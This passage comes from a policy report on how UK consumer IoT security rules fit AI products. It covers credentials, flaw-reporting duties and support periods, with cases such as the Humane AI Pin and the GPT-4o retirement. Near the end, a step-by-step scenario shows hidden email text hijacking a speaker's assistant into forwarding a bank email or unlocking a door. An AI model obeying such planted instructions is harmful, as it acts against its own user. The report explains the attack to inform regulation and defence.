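This key works much like a default password, since anyone who learns it from one speaker gains access to something all the speakers share. It is worse in one respect, because the maker can't cancel it for a single stolen speaker without cutting off every customer until their speakers receive a new key. A safer design keeps the provider's key on the maker's server and gives each speaker a separate credential that the maker can cancel individually. The password rule covers the software on the speaker, but it would not apply to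 the shared key because it explicitly excludes API keys.

In the third design, parents use a website to read what their children have said to a talking toy. Each parent chooses a password, but the website doesn't check which child's conversations belong to which parent, so anyone who creates an account can read every child's conversations. The password rule doesn't cover the website, which is a cloud service. Even if it did, the website would pass, because users choose their own passwords.

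### A broader rule for AI

The nearest equivalent to the ban on default passwords would be a ban on shared or missing credentials on any route to the model or to a user's data. "Credential" here would include API keys and other secret keys as well as passwords. This would catch the open control page and the speaker's shared key. It would miss the toy's website, where each parent has a credential of their own and the fault lies in what it opens. A workable rule therefore needs three parts:

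1. Any route that lets someone send requests to the model from elsewhere, change its instructions or read a user's data must ask for a credential.
2. Any secret credential that the maker supplies must be unique to one unit or one customer.
3. A credential must give access only to the data and functions of the person or device that holds it.

The rule would need some exceptions. A person standing beside a smart speaker can talk to it without logging in, and few owners would want that to change. The first part should exempt speech and physical buttons, although a speaker that can unlock a door might still need a spoken PIN for that command. A company should also be free to offer a public chatbot without accounts, as long as visitors can't use it to reach anyone else's data or instructions.

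The Superbox is a good reason not to make a further exception for connections from the same computer, at least for agents that can run programs or read private files. Developers often rely on these connections, but software could create a random credential when the owner installs it and pass it to the owner's other programs automatically, which would keep most of the convenience.

Ministers could use their existing powers to apply such a rule to the cloud service behind a speaker or toy, but applying it to the laptop agent would probably require other legislation. Even a perfect login would not stop prompt injection, because the attack can arrive in an email or web page that the owner has asked the AI to read.

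### Could an inspector check it?

A rule is easier to enforce if both the maker and the inspector know what would satisfy it. *Best Practices for IoT Security* (Bellman and van Oorschot, 2020) analysed 1,014 pieces of security guidance and found that 91% described a desired outcome without giving an action that would achieve it. It gives "no default passwords" as an example of an outcome that still strongly suggests what to do, and "validate input data" as an example of a vague one, which leaves a maker to work out which data to check and how.

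The first part of the proposed AI rule falls between these. It is specific about any route the inspector knows of. To test a speaker or a home AI box, the inspector could join the same network, list the connections the product accepts and try each one without logging in. The TV boxes in Kimwolf would have failed this test after one command. But the words "any route" also cover connections the inspector has not found, such as a forgotten test server in the maker's cloud.

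Makers could help by listing every route to the model and to user data, along with the credential each one requires. Van Harten and colleagues similarly propose that makers of ordinary devices declare whether each product has the features that security advice refers to. They point out that the European standard already contains a form in which makers can record which provisions a device meets. The inspector could then test an AI maker's list and treat an undeclared route as a breach without having to prove that anyone had used it.

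An inspector could check for shared secrets by buying two units and comparing them. This is easy for passwords printed on labels, but comparing API keys requires extracting the software from both units, and a device that protects its keys well will hide them from the inspector too. Matching keys are not always a fault, since some keys only identify an app and don't give access to anything private. The inspector would often need the maker's records to tell whether a match is a fault.

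The third part needs two test accounts. The inspector logs in as one imaginary parent and requests the other's conversations. This test takes little work and would have immediately exposed the fault in the toy's website. Because it probes a company's live servers, the inspector would need the company's permission or a clear legal power. A product that passed could still be unsafe on routes the inspector had not tested.

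The results would go out of date faster than a camera's. A camera's login usually stays the same until its next software update, but a maker can change its cloud service at any time without customers noticing. The maker would therefore have to repeat the tests and keep the results whenever it changed how people log in or where it stored their data. An inspector could check those records and rerun a few tests without warning.

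## The duty to publish a way to report security flaws, and what counts as a flaw in an AI product

People outside a company often find security flaws in its products before the company does, but they can help only if someone there reads their reports. The reporting rule therefore requires each manufacturer to publish a contact for these reports and to state when the sender will receive an acknowledgement and updates.

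### One report from discovery to fix

In 2024 testers at Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, found several security flaws in a video doorbell from the Chinese company Eken. According to Consumer Reports' *Who Ya' Gonna Call?*, the testers could not find an email address or web form for security reports, so they wrote to Eken's general support and information addresses. Eken did not reply until they had published an article about the flaws. It then said their emails must have gone to spam, and it eventually fixed the doorbell.

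| Step | What happened with the doorbell | What the British rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher looks for a contact | The testers found none | The manufacturer must publish at least one |
| The manufacturer acknowledges the report | Eken replied only after the article appeared | It must publish when it will do this |
| The manufacturer keeps the researcher informed | The testers heard nothing before they published | It must publish when it will send updates, until it resolves the issue |
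| The manufacturer fixes the flaw | Eken eventually did | Nothing |
| Someone tells the public | Consumer Reports did, before Eken had replied | Nothing |

None of the three rules requires a manufacturer to fix a reported flaw. Even the rule on support periods sets no deadline for fixing any particular flaw.

Read literally, the reporting rule requires a company only to publish when it will send an acknowledgement, not to send one. A company could promise a reply within five days, ignore every report and argue that it had complied. A regulator could answer that a company that never meets its deadline has not told people when they will hear back. The regulator's argument seems better, but the Regulations do not settle the point.

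A manufacturer can also comply by following the matching provision of ETSI EN 303 645 or three paragraphs of ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure. Vulnerability disclosure means telling a manufacturer about a flaw privately, so that it can fix the flaw before the public learns of it. The three ISO paragraphs cover receiving reports, acknowledging them and staying in touch with the reporter. The manufacturer must still publish how to send a report and when the reporter will hear back. The ISO option probably demands more than the rule itself, since a manufacturer that never answered reports could hardly be following the paragraph on acknowledgements. But a manufacturer can choose to follow the rule instead.

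The published instructions for reporting a flaw must be in English and free, and people must be able to read them without asking for them or giving personal details. These requirements apply only to the instructions, so a manufacturer could still require a name on the reporting form.

The rules also give no legal protection to a researcher who finds a flaw in, say, a smart speaker and reports it to the published address. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 case in which a researcher noticed that a City of York Council app for checking bin collection dates exposed other users' personal data. The researcher reported this through the council's own programme. The council announced a data breach and went to the police, who concluded that the researcher had not broken the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's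 main law against hacking.

### How many manufacturers have a reporting route

The security company Copper Horse, where Panesar and colleagues work, has surveyed manufacturers since 2018. It lists the manufacturers of the best-selling connected products at popular retailers around the world, then searches each manufacturer's website for a way to report security flaws.

In 2025, 199 of the 491 manufacturers (40.53%) offered a way to report security flaws, compared with 9.70% in 2018. Only 136 (27.70%) also gave timelines, as the British rule requires. The other 355 would break the rule if they sold covered products in Britain without publishing the missing information. But these figures do not measure British compliance, because the dataset is global and some of the manufacturers may not sell in Britain. The survey also gives small manufacturers the same weight as Samsung.

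New companies do worse than established ones. Of the 68 manufacturers added to the dataset in 2025, only 16 had a policy for handling reports, compared with 183 (43%) of the 423 already in it. This is a bad sign for AI gadgets, since many of their makers are likely to be new.

The researchers also checked the manufacturers of the top connected products at individual shops, up to 15 manufacturers per shop in 2025. The totals below count a manufacturer once for each shop that stocks its products.

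| Retailers | With a reporting route in 2024 | With a reporting route in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Six in the UK | 55 of 75 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) |
| Five elsewhere in Europe | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| Three in the US | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

All 15 manufacturers sampled at Currys, John Lewis and Argos had a reporting route, compared with 11 of 15 at Tesco and 9 of 15 at Amazon UK. Popular brands in large shops therefore do much better than the 40% figure suggests. Similarly, a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 75 makers of popular devices found that 72% had a dedicated security contact. However, a large manufacturer may still lack one. Consumer Reports could not find a contact at Mattel, which owns the toy brand Fisher-Price, and Copper Horse still listed Mattel without a policy in 2025.

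Even a published way to report flaws may not work. Tefal printed a web address for security reports in its product manuals, but when Panesar and colleagues tried it in 2025, the page no longer loaded. The fitness company Peloton takes reports through HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other companies. Peloton had responded to only 11% of reports within the times HackerOne recommends. Some products have nobody to report a flaw to. Walmart's website offered an unbranded GPS tracker for vehicles with a flaw that could reveal where the owner drives.

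### Did the Act cause the increase?

The share of manufacturers that offered a way to report security flaws rose faster between 2023 and 2024 than in any other year of the survey, and the British rules took effect in April 2024.

| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% | 21.6% | 27.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 40.5% |

The timing suggests that the Act had an effect, but the share in 2024 was roughly where the earlier trend would have put it. From 2022 to 2024 it rose by 8.5 percentage points, or about 4.2 points a year, compared with about 4.4 points a year between 2018 and 2022. The original group of manufacturers also stayed close to the researchers' 2022 forecast. The 2023 figure is a poor baseline because it was unusually low, which Panesar and colleagues link to a large expansion of their dataset that year. However, if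 the expansion brought in lesser-known companies, returning to the old trend may have taken some extra push.

The content of the policies is better evidence of the Act's influence. The share of manufacturers with both a reporting route and timelines more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, and the British rule requires timelines as well as a contact address. Some new policies mention the Act by name. Others are in the legal compliance section of the company's website, where few researchers would look, which suggests that the company's lawyers may have asked for them.

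The retailer samples are weak evidence of the Act's effect. Between 2024 and 2025 the British share rose by 13 points, while the share elsewhere in Europe rose by 16 and the American share by 32. Part of the American rise may come from a change in method, since the researchers counted 29 manufacturers at Walmart in 2024 and only the top 15 a year later. Companies that sell worldwide also tend to publish one policy for every country, so the British law could have raised the American figure, and preparations for EU law could have raised the British one. The Act probably pushed some manufacturers to publish policies and timelines, but these data don't show how many.

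### The EU's duty to report attacks

EU law now goes further than the British rule. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to tell the authorities about "actively exploited" vulnerabilities. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) explains that these are flaws that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used in a system without its owner's permission.

A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. It must also report severe incidents that affect the security of its products, even if no particular flaw caused them.

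The manufacturer files each report once, on a platform set up by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that the report goes to the agency and to a national response team, which passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. The first team can delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances, which makes sense if a leak would help more attackers. Britain's three rules would not require a manufacturer to tell anyone, even if it learned that criminals were listening through its baby monitors.

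It is too early to know whether the EU duty leads to faster fixes. About a week before the duty began, Brombach noted that the reporting platform was not yet available, so manufacturers had little chance to practise. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported that it was running by 14 September.

Many manufacturers may also confuse this duty with taking reports from researchers. Panesar and colleagues asked experts what EU law would require on vulnerability disclosure and got differing answers, even though some of the experts had helped write the technical standards. Panesar and colleagues also criticise a draft standard for letting manufacturers use a customer service address for security reports. That is more or less how the Eken reports went astray. The British rule probably also allows a customer service address,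 provided the manufacturer publishes it for security reports.

According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), the EU duty covers apps and computer programs as well as devices. It could therefore apply to the laptop agent that the British Act leaves out. The duty may work less well for the talking toy, because the 24 hours begin only when the toy maker learns of an attack, and it may never find out if the evidence is in the model provider's logs.

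### What counts as a flaw in an AI product

The Regulations do not define a "security issue". This rarely matters for a camera, but people complain about AI products for many reasons, only some of which concern security.

AI companies disagree about which reports of flaws to accept. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the reporting policies of 264 AI companies. They found no reporting route at 96 (36%), and only 48 (18%) had a policy that mentioned AI flaws. The last column below shows how many policies accepted or excluded each kind of flaw. The numbers are small because most policies did not mention the flaw in question.

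| Kind of flaw | Example | Policies that accept or exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software bug | One parent can open another family's recordings on the toy's website | 9 accept, 0 exclude (unauthorised access to data) |
| Prompt injection | Hidden text on a web page makes the smart speaker's assistant unlock the door | 10 accept, 4 exclude |
| Safeguard failure, or "jailbreak" | A user talks a chatbot into giving instructions that it is supposed to refuse | 3 accept, 8 exclude |
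| Harmful output | A toy gives a child dangerous advice, although nobody has attacked it | 10 accept, 12 exclude |

An ordinary software vulnerability is a security flaw whether or not the product contains AI. Prompt injection should count too whenever it lets an outsider see private data or control what the product does. Piao and colleagues point out that a company should want to fix a leak of customer data whether the attacker used a database command or a prompt. Some companies already work this way. Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, had fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code through its agent, even though its reporting policy did not mention AI flaws.

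Jailbreaks are harder to classify. Google excluded them partly because a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session", and partly because preventing them completely may be impossible. The first reason is fairly convincing when an adult tricks a chatbot into writing something rude, but much weaker when a parent has set limits on a child's toy. If an older brother can get past those limits by talking to the toy, he has bypassed a control the parent set to protect the child, and it seems reasonable to call that a security flaw.

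Other jailbreaks endanger people who have nothing to do with the product, for example by producing instructions for a weapon. Ministers would struggle to cover these under the Act, because a security requirement must protect connectable products or their users.

Harmful output without an attacker is a safety problem rather than a security one. Ten policies accept reports of it, but that count overstates companies' willingness because the category also includes "insecure output", such as when an app runs code from a model without checking it. Piao and colleagues estimate that 5% of the companies accept reports about discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, although these made up 41% of the public incidents they examined. Their database relies heavily on news stories, which probably inflates the 41% figure. Even so, parents need somewhere to report a toy that gives dangerous advice.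 A duty to provide this would fit better in product safety law, where the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 gives ministers wider powers. A company could still publish a single contact for all reports and sort them itself, so that parents would not have to decide whether their complaint was about security.

OpenAI argued more generally in its policy that problems with models are poorly suited to bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, because these problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". This may justify not paying for each report, but it is a weak reason to refuse reports altogether. The British rule contains no duty to repair, so a company would not break the law by accepting a report about a flaw it cannot fix.

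However, the manufacturer must say when it will send status updates until the "resolution" of an issue, which makes sense only if every issue is eventually resolved. If an attack on a model works in 40 of 100 attempts, and in 2 of 100 after retraining, it is unclear whether the company has resolved the issue. A version of the rule for AI should let a company close a report by telling the researcher how often the attack still works, or by explaining why it will not act. Researchers would need to state the date, the product version and the number of attempts, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Meta's policy excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced", which, applied strictly, would rule out an attack that unlocked a front door one time in twenty.

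### Payment and legal protection for researchers

About 40% of the AI companies that Piao and colleagues studied ran a bug bounty. The researchers found public information about rewards for AI flaws at 33 of them. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

The leading companies had quite different policies when the researchers finished collecting them in August 2025. OpenAI sent reports of problems with its models to a separate channel that paid nothing. Anthropic had expanded its bounty to cover attacks on its models' safeguards, and Google had a separate reward programme for reports of ways to abuse its products. These policies change often, and more than 15 companies had already updated their rules on AI flaws that year.

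Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% also offered researchers some form of legal protection, compared with 18% of the other policies. Usually the company promises not to take legal action against anyone who follows its rules. Consumer Reports recommends that device makers do the same, and warns that forcing researchers to sign non-disclosure agreements discourages them from reporting flaws.

Such a promise has a serious weakness when the product uses a rented model. A researcher who tests the talking toy for prompt injection sends attacks to the model provider's computers as well as the toy maker's. The toy maker can promise not to sue, but it cannot promise this for the provider, and neither company's promise binds the police.

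Ministers could narrow this gap by requiring manufacturers to publish which tests they allow and to obtain their model provider's consent to those tests. Protection from prosecution would require a change to the Computer Misuse Act, because ministers' power to set security requirements for products almost certainly does not let them create a defence to a crime.

Small makers of AI gadgets may do worse than these figures suggest. Piao and colleagues chose their companies from lists by Gartner, a market research firm, so the sample included the largest AI companies but few small businesses that add someone else's model to a simple product. A preliminary look at such businesses suggested that their policies did not yet address AI flaws.

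### Flaws shared by many products

Imagine that 30 toy makers rent the same AI model from one provider. A researcher finds a phrase that makes one toy repeat what a child told it the day before, and reports it to that toy's maker. The maker can add a filter for the phrase, but only the provider can change the model. Unless someone tells the provider, the other 29 makers' toys may remain open to the same attack.

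The British rule requires the first toy maker to accept reports about the model, but does not require it to forward them to anyone. The same problem exists without AI, as with the flawed children's watches that probably came from one factory. But a popular language model may be inside far more products than any factory makes, and their packaging does not have to mention it.

Piao and colleagues recommend that a company using someone else's model either forward relevant reports to the provider or name the provider and direct researchers to its reporting policy. Naming the provider takes little effort and would let researchers contact a company that is more likely to have a reporting route, since only 8% of model providers in the study lacked one. But an outsider often cannot tell whether a flaw comes from the model or from the instructions that the toy maker wrote for it, so a researcher may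 spend weeks writing to a provider that cannot fix it.

Requiring companies to forward reports therefore seems the better legal minimum. The law could give a toy maker a few days to pass on any report of a flaw that it cannot fix itself. A security requirement under the 2022 Act cannot bind a model provider, so the toy maker would need a contract that commits the provider to cooperate and to warn the provider's other customers.

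Each extra person who knows about an unfixed flaw makes a leak more likely, so the provider might want to repair the model before warning anyone. It could often do this faster than a device maker could fix a device, because a change to a model on the provider's own computers reaches every toy that uses the model at once, whereas each camera has to install a fix separately. Products that run their own copy of a model don't have this advantage.

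### Can companies cope with reports from AI?

AI now finds security flaws so quickly that companies may be unable to deal with them all. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes how AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP and Java, two widely used programming languages, and organisations then rushed to install the fixes. Installing fixes in a hurry can cause problems too. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed an outage at the National Security Agency on systems that had failed to restart after the PHP fixes. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the reporters that AI is better at exploiting flaws than repairing them.

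Many organisations were already slow to patch security flaws. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports an ENISA finding that 45% of surveyed IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems. A toy maker with one software engineer would presumably be no faster.

Suppose a company receives 25 reports a week and can investigate ten. After ten weeks it has 150 reports waiting, and if it takes them in order, a new one will wait 15 weeks. An automatic reply would still acknowledge each report within a minute, so the company could meet its published deadline for acknowledgements while a report of a flaw that let strangers listen to children went unread for more than three months.

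Refusing reports would not solve this problem, because the flaws exist whether or not anyone reports them, and attackers can use AI to look for them too. Grantham-Philips and colleagues write that Google has found criminals using AI to work backwards from a published fix to the flaw it repairs. A company that refused reports would give attackers more time to use flaws that researchers could have told it about.

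The outages are not good evidence against a reporting duty either. They hit large organisations that were changing complicated internal systems, and Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage. If hasty fixes caused some of the outages, companies should test fixes and release them to a few customers first, which a device maker can also do.

Companies can also make the reports easier to handle. Some AI companies already require researchers to disclose when they have used AI to write a report. A company could ask for a working demonstration, which would discourage people from sending unchecked AI output, and it could combine duplicate reports. If only three of the 25 weekly reports in the example were serious, a company that sorted them first could investigate those three within days.

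The British rule allows all this because it lets each company choose its own timelines, but it also lets a company promise an update "within a year". A fixed deadline for repairing every flaw would be hard to justify while the number of reports is growing quickly, particularly for model flaws that nobody knows how to remove. A deadline for reading reports and identifying the dangerous flaws would be much easier to meet, and flaws that attackers are already using could come first, as they do in EU law.

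## Published support periods, and AI products that change or are switched off

Reporting a security flaw does little good if the maker has stopped updating the product. The support-period rule requires makers to announce in advance how long they will provide updates, though British law does not require any particular length of time.

### What makers must publish

The Regulations require a maker to publish the minimum time for which it will provide security updates, and an end date. This information must be free, in English and easy to get, like the instructions for reporting flaws, but it must also be clear to someone with no technical knowledge. If the maker sells the product on its own website, it must show the period there as prominently as the product's main characteristics. Other shops do not have to show it. *Big brands leave consumers in the dark over smart product updates* (Which?,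 2024) criticised the government for this and for not considering a minimum length for support periods.

The law sets no minimum length for the support period, so a maker could lawfully promise updates for only one month. The rule seems not to apply to a device that cannot receive updates, since the rule covers only hardware and software that can be updated.

A maker may extend its support period but not shorten it. This protects people who relied on the published date, but it also gives makers a reason to promise less, since a maker that promises two years can add a third later. In 2024 Apple promised at least five years of support for iPhones but had supported some for more than six, according to Which?'s *How long will your smart tech last?*.

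The end date matters because makers count support periods from different days. Suppose a speaker goes on sale in January 2024, someone buys one in January 2027, and the maker stops selling it in January 2028. Five years of support would last until January 2029 if the maker counts from launch, January 2032 if it counts from purchase, and January 2033 if it counts from the end of sales. The buyer could therefore get two, five or six years. Counting from the end of sales gives the buyer the most support but fits the rule worst, because the maker does not know the end date until it stops selling the speaker. It can solve this by publishing an early end date and extending it while sales continue.

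### What makers have published

In January 2024, three months before the rule took effect, Which? reported that 31% of 224 brands stated how many years they would support their products. Another 11% gave vague answers such as "lifetime", and the rest had no policy or would not discuss it. Within days of the rule taking effect, Which? found that 76 of 128 brands (59%) gave a clear support period with an end date and 23 had an unclear policy. It found nothing from the other 29. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but the share of brands stating a support period nearly doubled even though the later test seems stricter. This suggests that the law had an effect.

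Makers found publishing support periods the hardest of the three rules. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a survey that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned before the rules began, found that only 9 of 33 makers already published support periods for all their products, while 19 had a contact for security reports and 17 met the password rule. Makers blamed complicated supply chains and small differences from the planned EU rule. Compliance across the industry was probably lower, since the researchers had identified 394 makers and some of those they reached declined to take part for fear of exposing their own failings.

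Cheap products on online marketplaces did far worse. Which?'s *Online marketplaces flooded with illegal smart tech* describes a check of 282 listings for wireless cameras and smart doorbells on Amazon, eBay and Temu in the first two days of the new law. The check found no compliant policy for 248 of them (88%), usually because the product had no brand and so no website to publish one on.

The United States has no similar law. For *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) spent up to three minutes on the product page of each of 184 devices. On 163 pages (88.6%) they found no support period or end date. For 30 of those products, they found the information elsewhere on the maker's website by searching Google, which is a good argument for the British requirement that it be prominent. One product page promised "lifetime"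 support, but the maker's support page showed that security updates had stopped in 2021.

Some phone makers still do not give British buyers an end date for security updates. For *Phone Security Updates* (2026), the technology site KBY Technologies checked eight makers' UK websites on 30 November 2026. Four gave a calendar end date, Apple and Google gave a number of years and a starting point, and KBY found no British end date for Nothing or Honor.

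The dates it did find were useful for comparing phones. Motorola's cheapest phone, the £70 moto e15, had about one month of updates left, while its £1,300 flagship had about seven years. Another Motorola phone cost £150 and had nine months left, which is about £200 per year of updates, compared with about £27 per year for a £129 Poco phone. The rule lets a careful buyer avoid the worse deal, but it does not stop Motorola from selling phones with so little support left.

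### The EU's five-year minimum

Article 13 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) requires support to last at least five years, or for the product's expected time in use if that is shorter. The European Commission can set minimums for particular kinds of product if makers' support periods prove inadequate. These duties apply from December 2027.

According to Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ*, buyers must also be able to see, at the time of purchase, the month and year when support ends, and the maker must tell users when that date arrives if this is technically feasible. The five years run from when the maker places each unit on the market. In a Commission example that Sorena cites, the maker of a unit placed on the market in January 2028 must support it until January 2033. If that unit then spent a year in a warehouse before being sold, its buyer would get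 only four years of support.

Separate EU rules already require five years of updates for phones, counted from the date the last unit goes on the market, 9to5Google reported. Motorola promised on its UK website to provide security updates for the Moto G17, a budget phone launched in early 2026, until February 2028, according to PhoneArena. Notebookcheck found no information about updates on the phone's German product page. British buyers could therefore see that they would get two years of updates, while German buyers might not have known they were entitled to at least five.

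A minimum support period is better for the many people who never look up the published one, though it probably makes the cheapest products more expensive. The exception for short-lived products could weaken the minimum for AI gadgets, because the maker of a novelty toy might argue that most children lose interest within a year.

Even the EU minimum does not guarantee that a product will keep working. The legal definition, quoted in the reference page *Support period*, concerns how long the maker must handle vulnerabilities. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Support Period* explains that this duty covers the whole product, including integrated components. The duty to fix flaws in a service does not by itself require the maker to keep the service open.

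### What counts as a security update

The Regulations define a security update as a software update that "protects or enhances the security of a product". For a camera, this usually means new software on the camera itself. An AI product can change in more places. One example is the toy that repeats what a child told it the day before if someone says a particular phrase. The companies behind it could respond to this problem in four ways.

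| Change | How it deals with the phrase | Who can make it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The model learns to refuse | The model provider | The toy may behave differently in other ways |
| New system instruction | The standing instructions tell the model never to repeat earlier conversations | The toy maker | A cleverer phrase may get round it |
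| New filter | Software blocks any reply that contains the child's earlier words | The toy maker | It may miss a paraphrase |
| Patch to the surrounding software | The cloud service stops sending earlier conversations to the model | The toy maker | The toy no longer remembers the child |

The filter and the patch are clearly software updates, and new weights almost certainly are too, since the argument that a model is not software is weak. A sensible regulator would also count an instruction in plain English, since it can reduce the risk, though a maker could dispute whether it is software.

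It is harder to tell whether a new model improves security. A provider may release one because it is cheaper to run or more fluent, but it may also be easier to trick than the old one. Nobody can tell this by reading the weights, so the toy maker would need to try the same attacks on both models and compare the results before calling the change a security update.

All four changes can happen on companies' servers, where the owner cannot see them. If the toy maker stopped working on security two years before its published support period ended, neither the owner nor an inspector could easily tell. Dated records of changes and tests would help, although the Regulations do not require them for this purpose.

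### When the service closes

Humane, an American start-up, began shipping the AI Pin in April 2024. The wearable device, initially priced at $699, let people talk to an AI model without a phone. On 18 February 2025 Humane announced that HP would acquire its software, patents and most of its staff for $116 million, but not the Pin business. According to *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million* (Nolan, 2025), the Pins would lose their connection to Humane's servers on 28 February, and Humane would delete all remaining customer data. Only people still within the 90-day return period could get a refund.

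The hardware still worked. Humane told owners in its FAQ that they could keep using "offline features like battery level", but not voice interactions or AI responses (quoted in Willison, 2025).

If Humane had sold the Pin in Britain and promised security updates until April 2027, cutting off the Pins in February 2025 would probably have broken the ban on shortening the support period. But Humane could have complied by keeping one server running to send security updates to Pins that did little except show their battery level. The rule would also have covered Humane's cloud software, but once Humane shut that software down, there would have been no flaws in it to fix.

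HP could argue that it owed the Pin's customers nothing because it had bought assets rather than the company. Consumer Reports' *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* (2025) calls for the law to rule out this argument and for HP to refund every buyer. It estimates that refunds for 8,000 Pins would cost $5.6 million, less than 5% of what HP paid.

Later that year, British customers lost service for another AI wearable, the Limitless Pendant, which recorded and transcribed conversations. When Meta bought the company, Limitless's chief executive promised to support existing customers through 2026, but not in every country. According to *Limitless has been acquired by Meta* (Siroker, 2025), the service ended in the UK, the EU and several other countries on 5 December 2025, and customers there had until 19 December to download their data before Limitless deleted it. A support period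 that applied to Britain would not have required the company to keep the transcription service running there.

Companies can give owners more notice before switching a product off. By June 2024 Hive had announced that its View security cameras would stop working on 1 August 2025, which gave owners more than a year to replace them.

### When a chatbot loses a model

A service can also stay open while the model behind it is withdrawn. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o once before and restored it after some paying users said they preferred its warmth and needed more time to adapt. By January, only 0.1% of users chose it each day. OpenAI had given longer notice for two GPT-5 models, announcing their retirement about three months ahead, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI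 to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026).

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the service kept working and existing conversations moved to newer models. The British rule would not have prevented this, even if it covered chatbots. Replacing an old model may well improve security, because a company with fewer models to defend can give each one more attention. The people who lost GPT-4o had a legitimate complaint, but it was mostly about losing a product they liked rather than about security.

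A company that builds a product on another company's model has to replace that model before it is retired. GPT-4o remained available to other companies' software, but OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* promises only "advance notice" before that access ends, without saying how much. In *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well* (Patel, 2026), a developer who used a smaller model through Microsoft's cloud asked on 14 February 2026 whether it would be retired on 31 March. If so, he had at most 45 days to switch before his live product stopped working.

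### Separate end dates for the device, the service and the model

A better rule for AI products would separate these promises. A talking toy on sale in December 2026 might come with the following dates.

| Promise | End date | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Security updates for the toy | December 2031 | New flaws in the toy's own software stay open |
| Cloud service | December 2029 | The toy can no longer hold a conversation |
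| Access to the current model | June 2027 | The maker must switch to another model |

Under the current rule, a shop could advertise this toy as supported until 2031, two years after it stops talking. Showing three dates would be more accurate but would confuse many buyers. The maker should therefore give the most prominence to the earliest date on which an advertised function could stop, which here is December 2029. A label could show the same date.

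The model's end date is the hardest to promise, because the provider sets it. If the provider guarantees only advance notice, a toy maker required to publish a date would have to guess. The toy maker could more honestly promise that the toy will hold conversations until December 2029, without naming the model. To keep that promise, it could test another provider's model in advance, or choose a model whose weights anyone can download and run it on rented computers. Running a downloaded model removes the risk that the provider will retire it, but leaves the toy maker to fix the model's flaws itself.

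Keeping the promise also costs money. If the cloud service and model cost 50p per toy each month, three years of conversation costs £18. A rival that plans to close its service after six months needs to set aside only £3, so it can charge £15 less. If both makers published the date their service ends, parents could see that the extra £15 pays for two and a half more years of service.

A published support date doesn't help buyers much if the company runs out of money. A solvent company could owe them a partial refund, such as £40 on a £60 toy that worked for only one of the three years promised. A start-up would have to keep the refund money in a separate account so that buyers could still be paid if it failed, and that might keep some small firms out of the market.

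Ministers could probably use the 2022 Act to require a date for the cloud service if closing it would cut off security updates. A promise that the toy will keep talking is mainly about whether the product works, so it would fit better under the 2025 Act's power to ensure that products operate "efficiently or effectively".

These dates matter less for chatbots that are free or paid for monthly, since a customer who loses a favourite model can leave without having wasted the price of a device. Customers still need time to retrieve their data. Humane's customers had ten days and British Pendant owners had two weeks, which someone on holiday could easily miss. Requiring at least 90 days between announcing a shutdown and deleting data would cost a company little.

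## Attacks through content and data flows that the three rules do not address

A smart speaker could meet all three security rules and still unlock the front door for a burglar. Suppose its maker gives every unit a unique password, publishes a contact for security reports and promises updates until 2031. The speaker's assistant could still read a stranger's email and follow a hidden instruction to unlock the door. The attacker never logs in, so the unique password doesn't stop the attack. Updates can make the attack less likely to work but probably can't rule it out.

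The three rules also do not limit where a product sends what people say to it. A toy maker could keep a child's recordings indefinitely and pass them to ten other companies without breaking the rules, though data protection law might prevent this.

### How an email can take over an assistant

Imagine that Priya has connected her speaker's assistant to her email account so that it can read and send messages for her. An attack could go like this:

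1. A stranger emails Priya what looks like a parcel notice. It also contains text, invisible to her, asking for her latest bank email to go to another address.
2. The next morning, Priya asks the speaker to summarise her new emails.
3. The speaker maker's cloud service fetches the emails and sends them to the model, together with Priya's question and the maker's standing instructions.
4. The model treats the stranger's text as part of its task. It returns a summary and a structured command to forward the bank email.
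5. The cloud service carries out the command, because Priya has allowed the assistant to send email. She hears only the summary.

Every login in this example was genuine. If Priya had also connected her front door lock, the attacker could have used the hidden text to tell the assistant to open it.

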